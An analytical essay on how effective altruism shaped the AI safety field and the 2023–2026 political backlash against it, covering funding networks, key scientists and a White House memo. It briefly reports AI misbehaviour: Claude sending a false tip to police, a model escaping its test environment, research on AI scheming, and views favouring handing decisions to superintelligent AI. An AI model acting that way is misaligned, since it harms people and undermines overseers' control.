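A student worried about AI can now get help at every stage of a career. 80,000 Hours, a charity that began in Oxford in 2011, gives free career advice and has recently made AI its main focus. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. MATS, a training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Most of these programmes depend on the same few donors.

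Some effective altruists dislike the change. A contributor to their forum argues in *The soul of EA is in trouble* that 80,000 Hours used to help people compare causes, and is now "effectively saying the analysis is done". This complaint suggests that AI safety, which effective altruists built up, has since taken over a good part of their movement.

The best-known academic study of this system is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed published with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue, in the summary on the website of Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future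 Fund, a foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and followed the people and projects from there. They looked at four areas:

- **Career advice and web forums.** Newcomers learn the vocabulary here and meet people who can hire or fund them. Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many had studied computing, maths, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*.
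- **Forecasting.** People estimate when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. The answers turn a matter of opinion into a number that others can quote.
- **Research.** Much of it appears first on forums, without formal peer review, and others build on it within days.
- **Prize competitions.** A funder offers money for work on a question and so draws in people who had never thought about it.

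Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that the community has merged its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. Because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, they can keep influencing the debate. Ahmed has since become more critical. The title of her 2025 talk, announced in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), refers to "the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture", the dominance of a single way of thinking.

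The study describes well how people enter the field, but it has two limits that matter when others use it in policy arguments. Researchers who start from an effective altruist funder's list of grants will find effective altruists, and may miss people who came to AI safety another way. The study also deliberately leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so readers can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, such as economics, that also have their own jargon, canon and friends who fund each other.

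The journal issue was also insular in some ways. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had gathered papers that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. The editors blame those struggles on reviewers who didn't want to hear about power, which may be true, but AI safety researchers who publish on their own forums give similar reasons for avoiding mainstream reviewers.

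Policy writers use the study to explain who drives the debate. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 warning and cites Ahmed and her co-authors on the culture behind much of today's research and policymaking. The two claims are compatible, since a later community could have taken up Wiener's concern.

People in the field have mostly accepted the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats monoculture as a real risk and notes that the study by Ahmed and her co-authors observed a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Its only objection is that the study proposed no standards for better research. It suggests some, such as publishing data and documenting how others tried to break a result.

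### How Russell, Hinton and Bengio came to the concern

When critics call AI risk concern an effective altruist idea, its defenders usually point to Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three senior computer scientists who share the concern. Their support is good evidence that the concern extends beyond the movement, but all three had encountered the movement's ideas before they spoke out.

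Russell has the best claim to have become concerned independently. In 1995, five years before the Singularity Institute existed, the first edition of his AI textbook with Peter Norvig had a section called "What if we do succeed?" Later editions discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so Russell knew their work by the time he began warning the public in 2013. In 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out, he wrote a newspaper article on the danger with Stephen Hawking and others. Effective altruist money came later, in 2016, when Open Philanthropy helped him start the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

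Hinton heard the argument from Bostrom. In *The New Yorker* in 2015, the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian described a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he carried on with his research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He thought human-level AI was decades away. He changed his mind in early 2023 and left Google that May so he could speak freely. He changed his mind mainly because copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which brains can't do. Turing had made a similar point in his 1951 radio talk.

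Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research in 2015, and in 2019 he provided a quotation for the cover of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. David Krueger, who had worried about extinction for years, did his doctorate at Bengio's institute in Montreal. But Bengio didn't make the danger his main subject until 2023, after he saw from ChatGPT how fast the technology was moving. He has said he didn't take the risk seriously earlier partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. In 2025 he founded a non-profit called LawZero to develop safer AI, with Open Philanthropy and Tallinn among its donors.

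These three are therefore not independent discoverers, so their warnings don't count as three separate pieces of evidence. But they weren't simply repeating what they had heard. Hinton and Bengio knew the argument for years without acting on it, until the performance of systems they understood better than almost anyone moved them to act. They also had something to lose, because the warning reflected badly on their life's work. Their judgement deserves more weight on how quickly AI is improving, where they are experts, than on whether governments and companies could control it.

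### How closed the field is

Social ties in the field are close. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company staff who live and work together in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One of its examples is the evaluator METR, which began as a project of Paul Christiano's research centre. When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the SAFE AI Act would allow to limit companies' progress. He was also married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone acted improperly, but members of Congress could reasonably ask how the Center handles such ties.

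The field's publishing habits also kept outsiders away. Krueger asked colleagues outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, and one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers who study language software complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing their methods. Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability (finding out how models work internally), told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A reader commenting on the article agreed that the field is insular and said it communicates badly even when it addresses the public, with few human stories and little explanation for non-experts.

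Insularity can also distort research findings. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with 1970s studies in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that in both cases a small group of committed researchers were too ready to see what they expected. Several of these critics worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the criticism came from inside the field. It applies more easily to staged experiments than to real incidents such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

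Good evidence also supports the other side. Musk's money went to dozens of university teams in 2015, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a second conference, held in 2017 at Asilomar in California. AI safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments.

Opinion within the field varies more than "monoculture" suggests. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 AI safety experts answered the same broad questions between March 2023 and February 2024. They did not agree on what mistakes the movement had made. Some said it had been too insular, while others cited support for the leading AI companies, too much theory or the campaign for a pause. The sample is small, but a group that merely repeated its funders' opinions would be unlikely to count the funding of AI companies as a mistake.

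People can also read the same fact in opposite ways. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who accepted FTX money to buy time away from teaching and thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". She sees this as a way for an ideology to spread among people who haven't examined it. But a professor who doesn't know about the ideology is unlikely to be promoting it. Deciding between these readings would require comparing what such researchers published before and after the grant.

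The same is true of journalism. In *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, a UCLA DataX interview, Ahmed worries about philanthropies that pay to place reporters in major newsrooms. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported another such plan in October 2026, by a non-profit close to the AI safety movement. Funders can affect which subjects get covered, but Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published one of the harshest accounts of the people and groups that Coefficient Giving funds.

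It is harder to say what would have happened without effective altruists. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the movement's forum, suggests that the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about superintelligence anyway, because films had already spread the idea and language models were improving fast. That is plausible, and Hinton would probably have raised the alarm in 2023 even without Open Philanthropy. It is much less plausible that the same institutions would have existed. When politicians became interested that year, they found evaluators, policy researchers and draft proposals ready, and effective altruist donors had paid for many of these when few other funders would.

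## Effective altruism as a political target, 2023–2026

Effective altruists made no secret of funding AI safety, and Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website. Few people in Washington had a reason to look them up until 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a subject for legislation and reporters began to ask who was advising the legislators.

### Fellows in Congress and a bill in California

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers inside the US government through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics inferred that the fellows were drawing Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from harms such as bias. They also suspected the fellows of favouring licences for advanced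 AI, which would benefit established companies. Many of these critics wanted stricter rules for systems already in use, so at this stage the story helped AI ethics critics more than opponents of regulation.

The factual claim was sound, and a senator who takes advice on licensing ought to know who pays the adviser. Bordelon established where the fellows worked, but the inference also required evidence of what they told their bosses and whether anyone listened, which is much harder to find.

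Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices too, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It also reported that the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's order on AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev left open the question of how visions of the future reach policymakers. Part of the answer is that some arrive with experts paid by outside funders.

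In 2024 technology industry opponents of SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, took up the argument. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three sponsors, and Open Philanthropy had funded the centre. The opponents therefore presented the bill as an effective altruist project that would hurt start-ups, and wanted the governor to veto it.

The critics' best point was about Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, who had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The website Pirate Wires pointed out that a law requiring audits might bring the company customers, and Hendrycks gave up his stake. Disputes over disclosure should go roughly like this, with critics naming an interest and the clause it might have influenced, and the person involved giving up the interest.

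The broader charge was weaker, because the other two sponsors were a youth group and an organisation that campaigns on economic inequality, and the Hollywood actors' union also supported the bill. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were, and he did not mention effective altruism in his explanation.

### Sacks against Anthropic

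In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about being both hopeful and afraid. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become President Trump's adviser on AI that year, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

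Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied, since it had endorsed California's SB 53 and opposed a ban on state AI laws. But state legislators introduced around a thousand AI bills that year, many of them about deepfakes or hiring software, and one company can't have been responsible for them all. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small firms. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million, which weakens the charge that the law was meant to crush start-ups.

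Sacks wanted a federal override of state laws, and the executive order of December 2025 was a step towards one. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, and he denied any conflict of interest. If Anthropic's interests are a reason to check its claims about danger, the same applies to Sacks's holdings and his claims about regulation, though neither settles who is right.

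He called the wider network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner reports that the term covers organisations linked to effective altruism that push for tougher rules. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), it also covers former Biden officials. The term connects the movement's donors to the Democratic Party, a link that became much more important in 2026.

### The campaign of September 2026

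On 14 September 2026, the day President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, *The Free Press* published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir. Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and wrote that its ideas and money ran through the institutions that build AI and those that hope to govern it. He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, reported that Sankar had also used the phrase "attempted coup" about the movement.

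Sankar was largely right about the money, although the donor publishes the grants he called "unseen". He was also right that many effective altruists think a life counts equally in any country. His conclusion that they are trying to restrict Americans' access to the technology is harder to support. MIRI's proposed halt would keep people from using more powerful models, and a limit on the pace of development would delay access to them. But most of the laws in dispute require incident reports and audits, which don't stop anyone from using a chatbot.

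Palantir sells data and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies, and builds on models that others make. A slowdown or limits on military uses could cost it money. But Sankar said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic and that he didn't regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*), so he is not simply attacking a rival.

Sankar has also offered other explanations for the fear. Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion* reports that he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that secular people in Silicon Valley were using AGI to fill a "God-shaped hole", and that he also called doomerism a "fundraising shtick". The first explanation implies sincere belief, and the second implies a performance. Both could be true of different people, but Sankar doesn't specify which people in these accounts.

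#### The Department of War

The slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" came from the X account of Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The same account posted his remark on Fox News about a dystopian ideology. Both posts are therefore better evidence of what one official's office thought than of a view that had formed independently across the government, although the White House did repost the slogan.

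Nolan and Forlini quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, alongside Michael, but his remarks come from an earlier dispute. In February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth wrote that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" was meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Neither limit concerns extinction. Hegseth wanted the military to decide for itself how to use a product it had bought, and a reader can agree or disagree with him without having a view on the Oxford philosophers associated with effective altruism.

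#### Hoaxes and psyops

Trump himself mostly spoke of conspiracy rather than philosophy. He grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the threat open-source AI posed to the leading companies.

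Basu recounts that Trump also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. The question is awkward for Sacks, because if the rules would cripple the companies, asking for them looks sincere, or at least foolish, rather than like a scheme to make money. An opponent of the rules can reasonably argue that they would help Anthropic or that they would ruin it, but should not argue both.

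The administration was quietly split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). In public, however, it appeared more united, and effective altruists had become the enemy in what Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) presented as an organised effort to promote AI.

### Following the money

Other attacks that month focused on funding. On 17 September, Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. One subject of the article was the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists in newsrooms to cover AI.

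The commentator Kevin Bass had made a bigger claim on X three days earlier, after what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Because the foundation pays for much of AI safety, he argued, the evaluator METR can't risk harming Anthropic, and the same money pays journalists at Tarbell to spread alarm. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

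The dollar figures are Bass's own. Moskovitz did invest early in Anthropic, and his fortune supports Coefficient Giving, but METR is not on Anthropic's payroll. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it announced $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the TED conference organisation.

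Even if Bass is right about everything except the payroll, the conflict of interest he describes is mostly a reason to doubt METR when it reports that a Claude model is safe, rather than when it reports that one is dangerous. An evaluator whose donors own Anthropic shares would have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, since a bad report could lower the value of those shares. Bass wants to discount METR's alarms, arguing that alarm is good for Anthropic because it creates hype and may bring favourable rules. That might be true of general talk about superintelligence, but it is much harder to believe of a finding that one company's product broke out of its test environment.

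#### Who spread the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine had appeared before September, and all became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

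Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, *All-In*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. Johnston also found prominent accounts with no known ties, and a few on the left that dismiss AI risk as company hype.

Johnston's count can't show how much of the backlash was coordinated. He chose accounts because they were pushing the story, so his sample is weak evidence about critics in general. The sudden rise after a resignation thread with 173 million views could also have happened without coordination, because many people with an opinion would have posted at once. Johnston fairly acknowledges that well-funded groups on his own side promote warnings about AI, and his main claim is that the accusation fits the accusers equally well. I think he is right, but that is a reason to examine both sets of claims. Showing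 that Andreessen Horowitz paid to spread an argument doesn't refute the argument, just as Moskovitz's money doesn't refute METR's work.

Both sides had plenty of money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which has effective altruist funding. According to figures compiled from campaign filings in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), political groups that favour AI had spent $27.9 million on the midterm elections by early November, and groups that favour restrictions had spent $44.4 million. Anyone who thinks the side with more money is manipulating the public would have to say the same of the safety groups in 2026 and of their opponents in 2025.

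### Checking the White House memo

A political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote a memo about effective altruism that circulated there in the week of 21 September. Axios obtained a copy. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an attempt to present the movement as a cultish fringe and Amodei as one of its founders. The adviser's central claim was that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline".

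The claim that concern about AI risk came from effective altruism is fair as a description of careers, since the same few donors fund most stages between career advice and a research job. But it fails as an account of the idea, which is decades older than the movement, and it leaves out people like Hinton, who were persuaded by progress in AI.

#### Did Amodei found the movement?

Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, and Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. All four owed a good deal to the philosopher Peter Singer's writing on charity in the 1970s. Amodei founded neither organisation. The adviser's weaker claim that he was among the people who "built the network" is closer to the truth, since he advised Open Philanthropy on AI and shared a house with Karnofsky. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, places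 him "among the very first EAs" and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Émile Torres is a philosopher and fierce critic of the movement from outside Trump's camp, so that description also needs some care. But an anonymous 2025 post on the effective altruists' own forum also listed Amodei among the early signatories of the Giving What We Can pledge.

The memo's section on "the Anthropic knot" concerns Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky. Axios describes Karnofsky as having once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety, although Open Philanthropy also worked on other causes. Anthropic does have ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky joined its staff in 2025, and Zachary Robinson, who went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the first trustees of the body that chooses part of Anthropic's board.

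The adviser also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried in the memo but doesn't connect him to its other charges. One possible connection is that Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Their bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers, so any influence the investment gave him is gone.

#### Shrimp, abortion and machine minds

Most of the memo is about values. The adviser wrote that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans.

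| Charge | What effective altruists do or believe | Bearing on the AI bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners over citizens | Most think a life counts equally anywhere, and GiveWell's money mostly helps people in poor countries | None |
| Shrimp over families | Some pay for less painful ways to slaughter farmed shrimp, a small part of their spending | None |
| Future people over the living | Many longtermists give future generations great weight, and others in the movement disagree | Affects how much cost a person will accept to avoid extinction |
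| Machine minds over Americans | Some study whether AI systems could have interests that matter, and Anthropic has a programme on this | None in these bills, though it matters for laws on the legal status of AI |
| Abortion and veganism | The movement takes no position on abortion, and many members avoid meat | None |

Curi and Caputo point out that the adviser didn't directly tie abortion, veganism or digital minds to Amodei. The charges are also hard to reconcile. If effective altruists cared too much about people who don't exist yet, one would expect them to oppose abortion, and the memo's intended reader presumably wouldn't object to that.

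The third row is the only one where the philosophy makes a real difference to policy. Someone can want to prevent extinction without being a longtermist, since it would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive now. But suppose that delaying AI by a year would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, that would save about 8 million lives on average. Around 60 million people die each year, so if getting AI medicine a year earlier would prevent more than about one in seven of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born would still think the delay was overwhelmingly worth it. The numbers other than the population figures are invented, but they show how two people could agree about the danger and still disagree about Amodei's call to slow down.

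A legislator might therefore reasonably ask a witness how much of the case for a slowdown depends on concern for people in the distant future. The adviser came close to raising this question before changing the subject to shrimp.

### Fair questions and guilt by association

Shared funding deserves scrutiny when it could affect a particular decision. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Congress ought to know who pays such evaluators and whether those donors own shares in the companies. Readers of an article about AI should know whether a philanthropy paid the journalist's salary. Voters have a similar interest in knowing that Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, that supports AI regulation. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported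 the donation from a public filing in July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Disclosure addresses some of these concerns, but others need rules, such as a ban on evaluators' donors owning shares in the companies being evaluated.

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) uses guilt by association to oppose a requirement to place evaluators inside companies. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that one AI safety researcher used to study disinformation and once wanted special censorship measures against Trump. It is hard to see how a person's views on immigration would alter the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. The complaint about censorship has slightly more merit, because a government evaluator could in principle press a company to make its model suppress opinions.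 A legal limit on what evaluators may demand would address that risk better than examining their past opinions.

People can easily make the same mistake with surveys. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32. These figures make the movement easy to caricature. They also suggest that it will miss things a more mixed group would notice, but they are not evidence about whether a model will obey an order to shut down.

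People also tend to assume that anyone who holds one of the movement's beliefs holds them all. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes Torres for this, because the acronym TESCREAL groups effective altruism with six other ideologies. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Asterisk has effective altruist funding, but readers can check this claim by asking a few effective altruists.

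### The replies and their weaknesses

Anthropic has mostly answered by denying the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the document that sets out Claude's values, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement.

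These statements may be accurate, and a person can support a movement at 27 and leave it by 40, but they are a poor defence. The marriage, the early investors and the trustees are all on record, so a reporter can easily make the company look evasive. By denying the label, Anthropic also concedes that it would be damaging if true. The company could say instead that several of its founders came out of effective altruist circles, that those circles were early to take the danger seriously, and that outsiders should check its claims for that reason.

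Others reply that concern about AI has spread far beyond the movement. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Celeste Maloy are not effective altruists, and Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to tell pollsters that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). This is a good answer to anyone who calls the worry sectarian, but it doesn't show that the worry is correct. Funded campaigning has also helped with part of the spread. In July, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, launched a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic had given the group $20 million in February. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, has also begun giving to Republican causes (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic's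 Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*). His gifts weaken the charge that the company is an arm of the Democratic Party, but they also give cynics something new to criticize.

Philosophers tend to prefer a third defence, that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it. That is true for a listener who can follow the whole argument, but most members of Congress can't judge alignment research for themselves and have to decide whom to believe, which is why the fellows' salaries mattered in 2023. The defence also helps little with a personal estimate like Hubinger's 10%, though it does cover a test that another laboratory can repeat.

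### Critics with opposite aims

People now use the same criticisms of effective altruism to argue for contradictory policies. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), the libertarian writer Matthew Petti borrows Torres's acronym to argue against regulation. He thinks that people who build AI and people who fear it share a nearly religious belief in superintelligence, and that their proposals would give an unaccountable monopoly control of the technology. The risk of monopoly is a serious objection to licensing, whether or not anyone involved has ties to effective altruism.

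Petti is less careful when he presents *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios from the AI Futures Project, as the clearest statement of what effective altruists want. In its happier ending, American laboratories merge under presidential control and a world government follows. Petti finds this dystopian, but *AI 2027* says it does not recommend the course of events in that ending.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also thinks the people at the laboratories are strange, but he concludes that the government should intervene. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he writes that they are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". A senior White House official told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" to meet Trump. The White House memo used the movement's strangeness to discredit warnings about AI, while Newport uses the laboratories' strangeness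 to argue for regulating them. Strangeness supports both arguments equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

#### The split among safety advocates

One of the sharpest attacks on effective altruism came from people who want AI development to stop or slow down. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine with ties to the Center for AI Safety. Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Opponents of SB 1047 had treated the centre as an effective altruist front, but Dan Hendrycks, who leads it, wrote in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines.

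Connor Williams's complaint about money is strong. Coefficient Giving's main donor invested in Anthropic, and the company's co-founders say they will give away most of their shares, so the movement's future income depends partly on the success of a firm it might need to oppose. Unlike the White House adviser, Williams uses this connection to argue about who should lead a campaign against the industry, and it is relevant evidence for that question. It is not evidence against the danger from AI, which he takes for granted.

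Funding doesn't reliably predict what people will advocate. MIRI took Open Philanthropy's money and wants a halt to frontier AI development, while many of the people building the most powerful models have no link to effective altruism. Humanists would need donors too, and much of the available money comes from people who got rich in technology.

On 25 November, six days after Williams's essay, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. The story also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs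 society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

These positions are compatible, since the chief executive can reject an eventual handover while some employees believe in it. Nobody outside the company knows how many do. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic and had an obvious reason to seem reassuring by comparison. Amodei's distinction is also less clear than it sounds, since an AI that allocates hospital beds or picks military targets is both completing a task and, to some extent, governing people. Congress could ask which decisions a company would never let its models make and put the answer into law.

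In September, Sankar had said that effective altruists wanted to control AI and keep it from everyone else. In this dispute, they were accused instead of wanting AI to control everyone. Each view has supporters near the movement, and they disagree fiercely with each other. The term "effective altruist" has become too broad to predict what someone thinks the government should do.

The day before the Axios story appeared, the conservative columnist Wilcox (2026) repeated Sacks's 2025 accusation in The Blaze. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, he described Anthropic's stock-market listing as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the rules. He listed the company's suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, among the campaign's methods. He could have argued against that specific policy, which has winners and losers, without calling Anthropic's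 creators cultish.

### Pinker on safety and doom

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay published in Quillette on 23 November, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", two things that the label joins. The essay continues a quarrel with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read rationalist blogger, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a bad way to find the truth.

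Pinker explained his doubts about an AI takeover in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thinks that people who expect one confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also argues that engineers develop technology gradually and test it before they rely on it. Safety is therefore an ordinary part of engineering, in his view, and predictions of doom assume that engineers would neglect it.

Pinker opens the 2026 essay with a passage from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, where an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. He remarks that the year in the title was six weeks away. When it was published, *AI 2027* gave 2027 as its authors' single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, as Pinker acknowledges. The vivid passage is an easy target because a story this detailed is nearly certain to get some details wrong. The general claim that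 people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on those details.

The argument from engineering is harder to dismiss, but it depends on companies testing enough before they release a product. Coxon resigned because he thought competition was preventing that. Wiener would probably have replied to Pinker that testing comes too late if the machine acts faster than the people checking it.

Still, the separation is useful in Congress, where people have used effective altruism to argue against every kind of AI bill. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can support incident reports and independent audits, which would be worth having even if sending false tips to the police were the worst thing models ever did. A legal limit on how fast AI may improve is much harder to justify without some fear of losing control of it.

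## The AI ethics critics' two histories

Several of these bills include independent audits. The practice is older than the bills, and much of its history involves people who don't expect AI to cause extinction. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, published "Gender Shades", an audit of three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe and grouped the photographs by skin tone. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A second audit the following year found that all three companies had reduced these errors.

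Gebru and other AI ethics critics tell two histories of their field and its rivals. In the displacement account, scholars of bias, labour and surveillance began research on harm from AI, and safety advocates later took over the subject. In the eugenics account, the pursuit of "safe" AGI descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Either could be true without the other. Critics use the displacement account to ask legislators to deal with present harms first, and the eugenics account to ask why anyone is trying to build AGI.

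### What the dates support

Software discriminated against people long before most of it was called AI. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had screened applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. The program copied the decisions of the human selectors, as its author had intended. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a general analysis, "Bias in Computer Systems", in 1996. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard showed that searches for names given mostly to Black babies were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Workshops that began in 2014 grew into the FAccT conference, which first met in 2018.

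These dates support the claim that the critics' field was first to measure harm in systems people were already using. In 2018, safety researchers still relied mostly on thought experiments and small demonstrations. The dates don't support the broader claim that worry about AI began with the critics, because Turing and Wiener expressed it decades earlier. Which side had the first institution depends on which organizations are counted. Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000, well before FAccT but after the privacy group EPIC, which dates from 1994.

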